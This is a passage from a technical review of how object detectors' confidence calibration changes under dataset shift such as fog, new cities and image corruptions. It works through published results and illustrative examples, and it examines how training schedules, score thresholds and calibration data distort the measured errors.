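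A second advantage of the design is that it compares two detectors on the same test images. On San Francisco's vehicles, the suburban detector scores 42.5 and a detector trained there scores 49.2, so unfamiliarity lowers the suburban detector's score by 6.7 points. The usual comparison, which follows one detector from its home test set to a new one, would show a loss of only 1.5 points, from 44.0 to 42.5, because San Francisco's vehicles are easier to detect. For the San Francisco detector, the usual comparison overstates the loss. Its score drops by 12.5 points when it moves to the suburbs, but a local detector would beat it by only 7.3.

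None of the calibration results above include a comparable detector trained on the target dataset. For example, FCOS's D-ECE rises from 15.1 on Cityscapes to 19.5 on BDD100K, but there is no figure for a comparable FCOS trained on BDD100K. If that detector also had a D-ECE of 19.5 on BDD100K, the rise would be due to the BDD100K images themselves rather than to the change of dataset between training and testing. The Waymo experiment's design could separate these two causes, but it measured only accuracy, not calibration.

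The same is true of most other work on geography:

- **Cars in different countries.** *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) compared laser-based detectors on Waymo's data. One trained on KITTI had an AP of 11.9 for three-dimensional boxes, against 85.3 for one trained on Waymo's own data. Seen from above, where height doesn't matter, the KITTI detector reached 45.2, which fits the paper's suspicion that the height of cars is hard to get right. The sensors differ as well as the countries.
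- **Traffic cameras.** The AI City Challenge, a competition, has a track in which detectors train on one city and face hidden images from that city and another. *DRAFE* (2026), an entry in that track, warns that discarding boxes too aggressively can remove uncertain but correct ones in the new city. *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection* (2026) attributes the "geographic" shift between traffic cameras to differences in how the sensors render colour and light.
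- **Views from above.** *Training Domain-invariant Object Detector Faster with Feature Replay and Slow Learner* (2021) cites a case in which accuracy fell between regions that the same satellite had photographed, because the colours changed. In *Satellite Image Time Series Semantic Change Detection* (2024), a study of labelling every pixel, new regions lowered accuracy by 32% on one dataset and 11% on another. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) argues that existing aerial benchmarks can't separate the causes of such losses.
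- **Wheat.** *Domain Generalisation for Object Detection under Covariate and Concept Shift* (2022) tested detectors of wheat heads on a standard split with unfamiliar sources, and reports their accuracy.

### From Boston to Singapore

One experiment, in *Query2Uncertainty*, does measure confidence. Beemelmanns and colleagues trained and calibrated the camera-based detector PETR on the Boston scenes in nuScenes and tested it on the Singapore scenes. Both sets of scenes share the same sensors and processing, according to *UniD-Shift* (2026), a segmentation study.

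The uncalibrated detector had a D-ECE of 10.1 points in Singapore. Without a D-ECE for Boston or an accuracy for either city, the effect of moving from Boston to Singapore on calibration error cannot be determined. The closest comparison is the PETR from the corruption tests, which was trained on data from both cities, but it had more training data and a different test set.

The recalibrated scores are more informative. A calibrator removes the calibration error that the detector already has in the original location, so most of the error that remains in the new city should come from the change of location.

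| PETR, D-ECE | Uncalibrated | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on both cities, ordinary scenes | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| Trained on both cities, corrupted scenes | 13.0 | 7.4 |
| Trained in Boston, tested in Singapore | 10.1 | 5.1 |

By this rough measure, moving to a city on another continent affected PETR's scores less than the corruptions did. A calibrator fitted in Boston still halved the error in Singapore, whereas the calibrators that Kuzucu and colleagues fitted on COCO did not improve LaECE0 on Obj45K. Part of the difference may be because the Boston and Singapore data share sensors and labelling rules, while COCO and Obj45K do not. The two results also use different measures. PETR's LaECE, which also depends on position, fell only from 26.7 to 24.7 in Singapore.

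Beemelmanns and colleagues also tried a calibrator that takes account of how closely the detector's internal features for an object resemble those for correctly detected training objects. It lowered the D-ECE in Singapore further, from 5.1 to 3.6. The detector's features could therefore be used to correct some of the remaining error without labels from Singapore.

PETR's estimates of its boxes' uncertainty fared worse than its confidence scores. For each box, this version of PETR predicts a range of plausible positions and sizes. The miscalibration area measures how much the share of true values inside these ranges differs from the intended share, and is 0 for perfect estimates. For position, it was 4.4 points on ordinary scenes, 5.1 on corrupted ones and 10.1 in Singapore; for size, it was 4.6, 6.2 and 11.8. *Query2Uncertainty* describes geometric features as relatively unchanged between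 locations, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers, although the smaller Boston training set may partly explain the Singapore results.

Recalibration in Boston also helped here, but less evenly, reducing the error to 7.5 points for size and only to 8.6 for position. *Can We Trust You?* (2019) had reached the more optimistic conclusion, from experiments on KITTI and nuScenes, that recalibrated box uncertainties can carry over to new datasets.

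## Why does calibration error sometimes fall when accuracy falls?

Two papers by Munir and colleagues compare how detectors without any calibration method perform on ordinary and shifted test images (seven comparisons in the 2022 paper and six in the 2023 paper). Accuracy is lower on the shifted images in all 13 comparisons, while D-ECE rises in five and falls in eight. Falls in D-ECE are clearly not rare, but eight in 13 is not an estimate of how often they happen in general, because several comparisons share a detector or a test set and one of the rises is only 0.1 points.

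Munir, Khan and colleagues' *Supplementary Material* to the 2022 paper reports four more comparisons in which accuracy falls, and D-ECE falls in all of them.

| Detector | Ordinary → shifted images | AP50 | D-ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | Sim10k → Cityscapes, cars | 90.9 → 48.0 | 14.9 → 9.0 |
| Deformable DETR | Cityscapes → Foggy Cityscapes | 48.3 → 29.5 | 16.1 → 8.2 |
| FCOS | COCO → COCO with fog at one severity | 50.5 → 37.6 | 24.0 → 22.2 |
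| FCOS | COCO → COCO with random corruptions | 50.5 → 27.9 | 24.0 → 23.3 |

The second row contradicts the 2023 paper, where Deformable DETR's D-ECE rose by 5.7 points in fog. AP50 was almost identical in the two papers, on both clear and foggy images. The contradiction extends beyond the unmodified detector, since D-ECE fell in fog for all three versions in the supplement and rose for all six in the 2023 paper. Some difference in training or testing must have reversed the change in D-ECE while barely affecting accuracy.

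D-ECE can fall while a detector gets worse because it drops the sign of the gap between confidence and precision, leaves out missed objects, and averages over whichever boxes remain above the threshold.

### The missing sign

A hypothetical test set shows the same 600 pedestrians in clear weather and in fog, and all of the detector's boxes go in a single confidence bin.

| | Clear | Fog |
|---|---|---|
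| Correct boxes | 420 | 210 |
| False alarms | 180 | 140 |
| Missed pedestrians | 180 | 390 |
| Mean confidence | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Calibration error | 15 points | 8 points |

In fog, the detector's calibration error nearly halves, even though the share of missed pedestrians rises from 30% to 65%. The error falls because the detector is underconfident on clear images, where its mean confidence is 15 points below its precision. Fog lowers precision by 10 points but confidence by only 3, which narrows the gap to 8 points.

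Kuzucu and colleagues rewrite the error of a bin as a sum over its boxes, which makes the mechanism easier to see. Divided by the number of boxes $n_j$ in the bin, it is

$$\frac{1}{n_j}\,\Bigl|\sum_{\text{correct}}(\text{conf}_i-1)+\sum_{\text{wrong}}\text{conf}_i\Bigr|.$$

Correct boxes lower the total, because no score exceeds 1, and false alarms raise it. In clear weather, correct boxes contribute −189 and false alarms +99, for a total of −90, or −0.15 per box. In fog, they contribute −100.8 and +72.8, for a total of −28, or −0.08 per box. In an underconfident bin, where the total is negative, an extra false alarm therefore moves the total toward zero and lowers the error.

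A drop in accuracy reduces calibration error only until precision falls to the level of the detector's confidence. If confidence stayed at 0.55 as the fog thickened, the error would fall to zero at a precision of 0.55, then rise back to 15 points at 0.40, where the detector would be overconfident. The FCOS results on COCO loosely fit this pattern, since the error is lowest on the foggy images, where the accuracy loss is moderate. But they don't really test it, because the harder set contains other corruptions.

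Whether the error rises or falls depends on the side from which the detector starts and on whether confidence or precision drops further:

| On clear images | Precision drops further | Confidence drops further |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Error rises | Error falls, unless the detector becomes strongly underconfident |
| Underconfident | Error falls, unless the detector becomes strongly overconfident | Error rises |

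Reliability diagrams published by Oksuz and colleagues show that Faster R-CNN was overconfident and ATSS underconfident on the uncorrupted driving images of BDD45K. Faster R-CNN's uncalibrated LaECE was 23.5 on nuImages, the dataset it was trained on, and 26.5 on BDD45K. This rise is consistent with the table, where error increases if an overconfident detector's precision drops further than its confidence. For FCOS, Munir and colleagues show diagrams by class under two kinds of shift and report both overconfident and underconfident detections.

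The same reasoning may explain why synthetic fog lowered Faster R-CNN's D-ECE and raised that of FCOS in the 2022 paper. Suppose that Faster R-CNN was overconfident on clear Cityscapes images, that FCOS was underconfident, and that fog lowered the scores of both by more than their precision. Then a single effect of fog would produce both results. Two observations support the assumption about the starting sides:

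- FCOS trains with focal loss, which tends to make predicted probabilities less extreme.
- Temperature scaling, which Munir and colleagues describe as a way of reducing confidence, lowered Faster R-CNN's error on clear images and raised that of FCOS.

This is an inference, because the paper's tables don't include the temperatures or the precision at the 0.3 threshold. It also can't be a general rule about fog, because the Faster R-CNN that Mahin and colleagues tested had a higher calibration error in real fog than on clear days.

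### Post-processing can reverse the starting side

The same network can start out overconfident or underconfident, depending on whether its scores are measured before or after post-processing, the usual removal of near-duplicate and low-scoring boxes. Huseljic and colleagues compared the two sets of scores for a version of Faster R-CNN that they had fine-tuned on giraffes and elephants. After post-processing, its probabilities for the two animals went from underconfident to overconfident, while its probabilities for "background" went from overconfident to underconfident.

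Filtering can have this effect without changing any scores. Suppose the network places five good boxes on one giraffe and one box on a fence, all with a confidence of 0.7. Huseljic and colleagues let several raw boxes match the same object, so five of the six are correct, and the network is underconfident by 13 points. Non-maximum suppression then keeps only one box on the giraffe, along with the box on the fence, which has no duplicates. Now half of the boxes are correct, and the same scores are overconfident by 20 points. This is only a likely explanation, since Huseljic and colleagues report the reversal without isolating which step of the filtering causes it.

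Post-processing also raised the calibration error over the probabilities of all classes from 7.7 to 14.0 points, but it lowered the top-label error, which considers only the most probable class, from 8.0 to 6.1. Whether post-processing made calibration worse therefore depends on the measure, although the diagrams clearly show that it changed the direction of the miscalibration.

A training setting can also change the scores. DETR, which needs no such filtering, was also overconfident about the animals and underconfident about background. Huseljic and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of it with a heavier penalty for errors on background. The best result came from a weight of 8.6 instead of the default 0.1, which brought both kinds of probability closer to the diagonal, and AP rose slightly.

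In weather tests, two studies can therefore use the same architecture but start with one detector overconfident and the other underconfident. This could have happened with Deformable DETR in fog, though it can't be confirmed from the published tables.

### Misses outside the average

Leaving out missed objects doesn't lower the calibration error by itself. It removes a penalty that would otherwise have grown with the fog.

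Counting the misses reverses the result of the pedestrian example. Huseljic and colleagues treat each miss as a fully confident prediction of background, which is wrong by 100 points. With a simple average of gaps, this gives

$$\frac{600\times 0.15+180\times 1}{780}=0.35\quad\text{in clear weather and}\quad\frac{350\times 0.08+390\times 1}{740}=0.56\quad\text{in fog.}$$

The error now rises by 22 points before rounding, because the extra misses outweigh the narrower gap on the returned boxes.

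In real detectors, the usual calibration error depends little on missed objects. Oksuz and colleagues broke down the errors of their self-aware detectors, which can reject an image and have recalibrated scores. Each arrow below goes from the result on uncorrupted images to the result on corrupted ones.

| Detector | Images | False alarms among returned boxes | Objects missed | Change in LaECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
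| Faster R-CNN | Everyday | 48.5% → 52.2% | 52.3% → 72.4% | +0.8 |
| Rank & Sort R-CNN | Everyday | 47.8% → 50.8% | 51.9% → 72.1% | +0.7 |
| ATSS | Everyday | 47.8% → 53.2% | 52.8% → 71.1% | +1.6 |
| Deformable DETR | Everyday | 45.1% → 49.6% | 50.7% → 69.4% | +1.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | Driving | 13.2% → 12.2% | 58.1% → 74.7% | −2.3 |
| ATSS | Driving | 14.2% → 14.3% | 55.7% → 72.5% | −2.0 |

The share of missed objects rises by 17 to 20 points in every row, whether the calibration error (LaECE) rises or falls. Some of these misses come from images that the detector rejected entirely. False alarms become more common on everyday images, where LaECE rises, but their share hardly changes on driving images, where LaECE falls.

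Lower precision can't explain that fall in calibration error, because precision didn't drop. The correct boxes also fit their objects about as well as before. Either the confidence scores moved closer to a nearly constant target, or corruption changed which boxes the detector returned. The published figures don't show which of these happened.

### The boxes that remain

Detectors tend to give distant, small and partly hidden objects low confidence scores even in good conditions, so a modest drop in fog or darkness pushes those scores below the threshold and removes the boxes. The remaining boxes mostly contain large, nearby objects.

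Suppose that in clear weather a detector returns 300 boxes on or near close objects, with a confidence of 0.80 and a precision of 0.85, and 300 at a distance, with a confidence of 0.40 and a precision of 0.65. The gaps are 5 and 25 points, so D-ECE is 15. Fog then pushes 240 of the distant boxes below the threshold, and to keep the example simple, the other boxes keep their scores and their precision. D-ECE falls to

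$$\frac{300\times 5+60\times 25}{360}=8.3\text{ points.}$$

Neither group is better calibrated than before. Overall precision rises from 75% to 82%, although the number of correct boxes falls from 450 to 294. Mahin and colleagues also observed higher precision and much lower recall with YOLOv8m at night. If the close objects had been the badly calibrated group, losing the same distant boxes would have raised D-ECE.

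Raising the threshold on clear images is a way to study this effect in isolation, because it removes boxes without altering the remaining ones. Oksuz and colleagues did so with ATSS on COCO:

| Threshold | Boxes per image | LaECE | LRP error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5.2 | 20.2 | 60.5 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 26.6 | 78.4 |
| 0.70 | 0.3 | 12.3 | 96.3 |

As the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.50, the detector returns fewer boxes and the calibration error rises. The error then falls by more than half between 0.50 and 0.70, where the detector returns only about one box for every three images. Changing which boxes are kept can therefore raise or lower the error by more than the changes reported in most of the weather and corruption results.

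Some indirect evidence suggests that detectors give low scores to faint objects in fog. Yoon et al. (2024), in *Enhancing Source-Free Domain Adaptive Object Detection with Low-confidence Pseudo Label Distillation*, trained a detector on Foggy Cityscapes using its own low-confidence detections, which similar methods discard. Their method reduced the share of missed objects, and those it recovered included trucks, buses and small, heavily occluded cars. This is consistent with the idea that the objects still detected in fog tend to be the easier ones, but the study did not measure calibration.

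With a very low score threshold, calibration error can also fall if a shift makes a detector return relatively more empty boxes with scores near zero. Such boxes are well calibrated, and in large numbers they outweigh the rest. When Oksuz and colleagues padded Faster R-CNN's output on COCO with worthless, low-scoring boxes until each image had 500, LaECE fell from 15.1 to 0.9, while AP stayed at 39.9 and LRP error rose from 86.5 to 99.2.

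*Correctness Metric Matters*, which studies the detection of tiny people in infrared drone images, similarly reports that averaging over detections distorts the measured degradation.

### When accuracy recovers but calibration doesn't

Conversely, detectors adapted to fog regained accuracy, but their calibration error often rose. SSAL, for example, raised FCOS's AP50 in fog from 20.4 to 35.0, but also raised its D-ECE from 18.4 to 22.1.

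Munir and colleagues tested the same methods on a shift from computer-generated to real images of cars, with and without TCD, their training penalty for poor calibration.

| Detector | AP50, Sim10k → Cityscapes | D-ECE, Sim10k → Cityscapes | The same with TCD | D-ECE in fog with TCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, not adapted | 37.6 | 12.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| EPM | 46.7 | 16.0 | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| SSAL | 49.5 | 13.6 | 8.5 | 19.1 |
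| Faster R-CNN, not adapted | 33.9 | 13.9 | 11.1 | 5.7 |
| SWDA | 40.9 | 14.6 | 13.8 | 9.3 |

Across both kinds of shift, there are six comparisons between an adapted detector and its base. Without TCD, adaptation raised AP50 in all six and D-ECE in all but one, EPM in fog. When both detectors in each comparison used TCD, adaptation again raised AP50 in all six and D-ECE in five, but the exception was SSAL on real cars. TCD lowered D-ECE for every detector, adapted or not. In fog, it lowered D-ECE by 12.9 points for unadapted FCOS, but by only 0.9 for EPM and 3.0 for SSAL.

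One explanation concerns pseudo-labels, the detections that a method such as SSAL treats as true labels. *Adversarial Attacked Teacher for Unsupervised Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2024) argues that biased pseudo-labels produce overconfident false alarms and underconfident scores for objects that the detector then misses. According to Deshmukh and colleagues, these errors can reinforce themselves because wrong detections with high scores become labels and lead to more false alarms, while correct detections with low scores never become labels, which reduces recall.

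Munir and colleagues tried a partial remedy, which was to use softer labels. A detection normally becomes a label with the value 1. With softer labels, a detection with a mean confidence of 0.6 over repeated runs and an uncertainty of 0.1 gets the value 0.6 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.54. Softer labels reduced SSAL's D-ECE on real cars from 13.6 to 12.7, and also reduced it in fog. Since they should lower the scores, the improvement suggests that SSAL was overconfident on balance.

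Pseudo-labels can't be the whole explanation, because EPM and SWDA instead train the network so that its internal features are similar for both kinds of images. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that calibration can deteriorate even when this succeeds, because it depends on the network's output scores as well as its features. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which isn't specific to detectors, adds that an adapted network usually remains less accurate on the new images than on the old ones. If its scores return to their old level but its accuracy only partly recovers, it becomes overconfident.

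A higher error after adaptation does not necessarily mean the detector is overconfident, though. If a detector is underconfident and its precision improves, the gap between its confidence and its precision widens. Adaptation also brings faint objects back above the threshold, and their scores may be less reliable than those of objects that were detected all along. FCOS may show the same pattern without adaptation. Munir and colleagues trained it on COCO and found an AP50 of 50.5 and a D-ECE of 24.0 there. On Pascal VOC, AP50 was higher, at 72.0, because the dataset has fewer classes and simpler photographs, but D-ECE was also higher, at 26.1.

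### Which measures to read together

D-ECE and AP, which are usually reported together, are computed from different sets of boxes. D-ECE usually excludes boxes with scores below 0.3. If fog lowers the score of a correctly detected car from 0.35 to 0.25, the car is excluded from D-ECE but can still count towards AP.

Interpreting a calibration error on shifted images therefore requires the mean confidence, precision and recall computed from the same boxes at the same threshold. Mean confidence minus precision shows whether the detector is overconfident or underconfident overall, and recall measures the share of objects it found. LRP error can serve as a single measure of accuracy. If the correct boxes in the pedestrian example have a mean IoU of 0.8, LRP error rises from 0.68 to 0.83 while the calibration error falls.

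Because gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the overall mean, a study should also give the signed gap and the number of boxes for each bin. With those, anyone can separate a change in the scores' reliability from a change in the mix. Let $w_j$ be the share of boxes in bin $j$ on ordinary images and $g_j$ the size of the gap there, and let $w'_j$ and $g'_j$ be the same quantities on shifted images. Then

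$$\text{change in D-ECE}=\sum_j (w'_j-w_j)\,g_j+\sum_j w'_j\,(g'_j-g_j).$$

The first sum is the effect of having more boxes in some bins and fewer in others, and the second is the effect of larger or smaller gaps within the bins. In the example with close and distant objects, the first sum is −6.7 points and the second is zero, so the loss of distant boxes explains the entire apparent improvement. In the pedestrian example, which has a single bin, the first sum is zero and the narrower gap accounts for all 7 points. This calculation can't detect a change of mix inside a bin, such as large cars replacing small ones at the same confidence, so results by object size would also be useful. Munir and colleagues list the effect of object size on calibration among the questions their 2022 study left open.

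## How much of the reported miscalibration comes from how detectors are trained and tested?

Some of the calibration error in these studies comes from how the detectors are trained and tested rather than from fog or unfamiliar cities. In 2024, Kuzucu and colleagues examined the usual test protocol, including the detector's training schedule, the confidence threshold and the images used to fit post-hoc calibrators. Changing the schedule or the fitting images affected D-ECE more than most of the published shifts do.

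### A training schedule made for COCO

The Deformable DETR whose D-ECE rose from 13.8 to 19.5 in dense fog was trained on Cityscapes for 50 epochs (passes through the training images). Fifty epochs is normal for COCO, which has about 118,000 training images. Cityscapes has 2,975, so the detector processed about 150,000 images during training instead of 5.9 million. Kuzucu and colleagues trained both Deformable DETR and Cal-DETR for 200 epochs and used larger images, closer to the full resolution of 2048 by 1024 pixels.

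| Detector, on clear Cityscapes images | D-ECE, COCO schedule | D-ECE, longer training and larger images | AP, COCO schedule | AP, longer training and larger images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 13.8 | 2.9 | 26.8 | 36.1 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.4 | 4.0 | 28.4 | 34.9 |

The new training lowered the unmodified detector's D-ECE by 10.9 points, nearly twice as much as dense fog had raised it. It also eliminated Cal-DETR's advantage. The training schedule and image size changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

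The new ranking of the two detectors is less certain than the overall drop. On 250 of the 500 validation images, the unmodified detector has a D-ECE of 3.2 and Cal-DETR 3.7 at a threshold of 0.3, but at the thresholds that minimise LRP error, Cal-DETR is slightly lower, at 3.4 against 3.5. Kuzucu and colleagues also left Cal-DETR's other settings unchanged, although a longer training schedule may need different settings.

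The longer schedule didn't produce a low error for every method. TCD had a D-ECE of 11.9 on Cityscapes in the 2023 study but 30.9 in the new one. Kuzucu and colleagues wrote their own version of TCD for Deformable DETR because no public code existed, so the difference may come from the implementation as much as from the schedule.

A D-ECE of about 3 also doesn't mean that the scores reflect how well the boxes fit. The retrained Deformable DETR has a LaECE of 20.8 on the 250 images.

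This part of the critique applies to the detectors trained on Cityscapes. The Deformable DETR results on COCO and CorCOCO come from a detector with a suitable training schedule. Kuzucu and colleagues don't report the retrained detector's D-ECE on foggy images, so we can't tell from the published figures whether the 5.7-point rise in fog would remain after better training.

Two versions of the FCOS detector responded to corruption in opposite ways. In the supplement to the 2022 paper, random corruptions slightly lowered the D-ECE of an FCOS trained on COCO. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2023) tested a more accurate FCOS, with an AP50 of 57.2, and its D-ECE rose from 22.0 to 24.7 under corruption. The papers don't isolate the cause, but the architecture alone can't explain the difference.

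### One threshold for every detector

Under the usual protocol, D-ECE and AP describe different sets of boxes, and neither set need match what a deployed detector would return.

A fixed threshold also favours detectors whose scores suit it. Among five detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues compared on COCO, Rank & Sort R-CNN had the highest D-ECE at a threshold of 0.3 and the lowest at 0.7. When they compared calibration methods for Deformable DETR, Cal-DETR had the lowest D-ECE at 0.3, but temperature scaling had a lower D-ECE than Cal-DETR at all the other thresholds.

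Measuring accuracy at the same score threshold as calibration error doesn't solve the problem. Popordanoska and colleagues compute both AP and calibration error on boxes scoring above 0.5. At that threshold, Rank & Sort R-CNN beats Deformable DETR by about 10 points of AP and ATSS by about 20, largely because it gives its boxes higher scores. With a suitable threshold for each detector, Deformable DETR does best, with an LRP error of 57.3, compared with 58.7 for Rank & Sort R-CNN and 59.5 for ATSS.

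Popordanoska and colleagues also average D-ECE over ten IoU thresholds, as COCO does for AP. This can leave a box with no best confidence. Take a box with an IoU of 0.74, alone in its bin, with confidence *p*. It is correct at the five IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.70 and wrong at the five from 0.75 to 0.95, so its average error is

$$\frac{5(1-p)+5p}{10}=0.5$$

for every value of *p*. A detector could score this box at 0.1 or 0.9 without changing the result.

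Some rankings hold when the threshold changes. On COCO, Kuzucu and colleagues tested the unmodified Deformable DETR and five versions trained to improve calibration, using both a threshold of 0.3 and thresholds that minimise LRP error. D-ECE is higher for all six at the LRP thresholds, but their order stays the same, from Cal-DETR, the best calibrated (8.7 at 0.3 and 9.7 at the LRP thresholds), to MbLS, the worst (15.6 and 18.7). The case for Cal-DETR over the other training methods is therefore stronger on COCO than its single win at 0.3 suggests. The comparison with post-hoc calibrators is much less robust.

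### Which images the calibrator learns from

Munir and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on Objects365 images for detectors trained on COCO, and on BDD100K images for detectors trained on Cityscapes. There was therefore a dataset shift between fitting and testing the calibrator, even when the test images came from the detector's training dataset.

Kuzucu and colleagues tested how the choice of calibration data affects isotonic regression. The uncalibrated Deformable DETR had a D-ECE of 12.8 on COCO. A calibrator fitted on Objects365 raised it to 14.2, while one fitted on held-out COCO images lowered it to 1.3, well below Cal-DETR's 8.7. AP was 44.1 before calibration and with either calibrator. On this evidence, the earlier comparisons greatly underestimated how much post-hoc calibration could improve results on ordinary test images.

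But the fitting images don't fully explain the reported miscalibration. Another experiment by the same group compares temperature scaling with isotonic regression, using operating thresholds that also come from the fitting images. The table gives the resulting D-ECE.

| Calibrator | COCO test, fitted on Objects365 | COCO test, fitted on COCO | Cityscapes test, fitted on BDD100K | Cityscapes test, fitted on Cityscapes |
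|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 8.0 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Isotonic regression | 13.2 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 0.8 |

Using calibration images that matched the test data greatly improved isotonic regression but didn't lower D-ECE for temperature scaling. Matching images did improve accuracy, as thresholds chosen on the other dataset raised LRP error by more than 3 points for both calibrators. Because the thresholds differ, the sets of boxes being compared also differ.

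A more basic limitation is that temperature scaling can't change a score of 0.5 in a detector such as Deformable DETR, which turns each raw output into a confidence score with a sigmoid function. The sigmoid maps 0 to 0.5, and dividing 0 by any temperature still gives 0. Suppose that boxes with scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 are correct 60%, 69% and 77% of the time. Adding 0.81 to the raw outputs corrects all three scores. No single temperature can, because any temperature that raises the 0.6 score lowers the 0.4 score.

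Platt scaling includes such a constant. In a version of the experiment that left low-scoring boxes out of the fitting, the constant reduced D-ECE from 10.0 to 2.4 on COCO and from 3.6 to 3.2 on Cityscapes. Results in the original studies also suggest that the baseline was weak. For the detector trained on Sim10k, D-ECE rose from 10.3 to 15.7 even though Munir and colleagues fitted the temperature on other Sim10k images. On Pascal VOC, where they fitted it on images from an earlier edition of the same dataset, D-ECE rose from 11.8 to 13.0.

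### What remains after proper calibration

Applying a good calibrator first makes the effect of shift easier to isolate. As the pedestrian example showed, an underconfident detector can appear better calibrated in fog because its precision falls towards its confidence. Once a calibrator has removed most of the initial gap between precision and confidence, a fall in precision can do little to reduce the calibration error. If the relation between scores and box fit stayed the same under shift, the error would stay near this lower level.

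Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on ordinary images and then applied it, unchanged, to the shifted ones. These are the LaECE0 results for Deformable DETR:

| Test images | Uncalibrated | After isotonic regression | Rise from ordinary images, uncalibrated | Rise from ordinary images, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 12.7 | 7.7 | – | – |
| COCO-C | 14.6 | 10.7 | +1.9 | +3.0 |
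| Obj45K | 16.4 | 17.2 | +3.7 | +9.5 |
| Cityscapes | 20.3 | 9.0 | – | – |
| Cityscapes-C | 21.4 | 16.4 | +1.1 | +7.4 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 18.5 | 10.0 | −1.8 | +1.0 |

Labelled images from the right source could correct much of the original error. On ordinary Cityscapes images, the calibrator removes 11.3 of 20.3 points. Calibration also helps on COCO, where uncalibrated LaECE0 ranges from 10.6 to 34.4 across 14 detectors, from Faster R-CNN to large recent models. Isotonic regression narrows that range to 6.7–8.9, and UP-DETR drops from 34.4 to 8.2. Most of the difference between these detectors therefore came from how they scale their scores.

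Yet the calibrated error rises under every shift in the table. On Cityscapes-C, the uncalibrated detector's error rises by only 1.1 points, but the calibrated detector loses most of the improvement from calibration. On Obj45K, that improvement disappears. Poor training schedules and badly chosen fitting images can't explain these rises, since this experiment avoids both, and the shift itself changes how accurate detections with a given score are.

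The fog result is much milder and reverses the direction seen without calibration. It averages all three densities of Foggy Cityscapes, whereas Munir and colleagues used only the densest. An unchanged average could therefore hide a larger error in the densest fog, where visibility is 150 m. The corrupted sets are also milder than those in many robustness studies, because their results are averaged over severities 1 to 3 and leave out the two strongest levels.

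The larger contrasts also appear in LaACE0, which compares each box's confidence with its IoU. With isotonic regression, LaACE0 rises from 23.1 on COCO to 25.3 on COCO-C and 33.3 on Obj45K. On Cityscapes, it rises from 23.7 to 25.8 under corruption but falls to 21.2 in fog. The evidence that calibrators work less well under shift is therefore strong for the new collection of photographs (Obj45K), moderate for corruptions and weak for synthetic fog.

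Three models that outline objects with masks instead of boxes show a similar result under corruption. After isotonic regression, their LaECE0 is between 7.5 and 8.2 on COCO and between 9.8 and 10.5 on COCO-C. Without it, their LaECE0 on COCO-C ranges from 13.0 to 32.8.

A different mix of object sizes, or different labelling rules, could break the fitted relation between score and IoU. A rise in calibration error after calibration therefore doesn't prove that the detector's output for each object has become less reliable.

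### How much could be chance?

Even perfect scores produce a calibration error above zero on a finite test set. In a bin of *n* independent boxes with a true precision of *p*, chance alone creates an average gap of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}.$$

At a precision of 0.7, chance alone produces an average gap of 3.7 points in a bin of 100 boxes and 1.2 points in a bin of 1,000. If a detector returned 5,000 boxes on the 500 Cityscapes validation images, spread evenly over the seven confidence bins above 0.3, chance would produce a D-ECE of about 1.4. Chance could therefore explain a good part of the retrained detector's 2.9, but not the original 13.8. The true uncertainty is larger than these figures suggest, because boxes in the same image share its lighting and scenery and so aren't independent.

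The localisation-aware errors leave less data in each bin because they use 25 bins for every class. Kuzucu and colleagues also had to use half of each validation set for fitting and the other half for testing.

| Test set | Images | Objects, approximately | Classes | Objects per class and bin, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 2,500 | 18,000 | 80 | 9 |
| Cityscapes | 250 | 5,250 | 8 | 26 |
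| LVIS | 9,800 | 121,500 | 935 | 5 |

LVIS relabels COCO's images with a much larger set of classes, many of them rare. On its ordinary test images, LaECE0 stays at about 17 for three detectors even after isotonic regression, roughly twice the level on COCO. Some classes have only one object in the validation set before the split, so there is almost no data to fit a calibrator for those classes. Sparse bins probably also add to the error.

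Rare classes can also affect the overall calibration error on Cityscapes, because each of the eight classes has equal weight. If the error for trains changes by 16 points by chance, the overall error changes by 2. If a detector outputs no train detections, the evaluation leaves that class out of the average. Corruption could therefore remove the worst class from the calibration error by making the detector miss every example of it, although LRP error would still count the misses.

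The number of bins alone can double the measured calibration error. For the uncalibrated Deformable DETR on COCO, LaECE0 is 12.7 with 25 bins per class and approaches 27.1 with thousands of bins, even though the detections are the same. Popordanoska and colleagues avoid hard edges between bins by using a smooth estimate based on boxes with similar confidences, but they still have to choose how similar the confidences must be.

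Most of the published figures have no error bars. In the Cal-DETR supplement, Munir and colleagues plot the mean and standard deviation of D-ECE over training runs with different random seeds, for the unmodified detector and their own method, on clear and foggy Cityscapes. Cal-DETR keeps its advantage on both. The supplement to *Bridging Precision and Confidence* has a similar plot. Neither supplement gives the number of runs or includes such a plot for BDD100K or CorCOCO.

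More seeds would not have exposed the problem with the schedule, since every run would have used the same one. Repeated splits reduce the influence of how the images happen to be divided. When Küppers and colleagues introduced D-ECE in 2020, they split the validation images at random 20 times, fitted on 70% and tested on the rest, and averaged the results. Kuzucu and colleagues' comparison uses one split per dataset and has no error bars, so small differences in their tables deserve the same caution as the differences they criticise.

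### The case for the criticised methods, and later protocols

Munir and colleagues argued for building calibration into training because post-hoc methods need a held-out set of labelled images, which practitioners often lack. They also stated which datasets they used for fitting and released their code and trained models, which made much of the critique possible.

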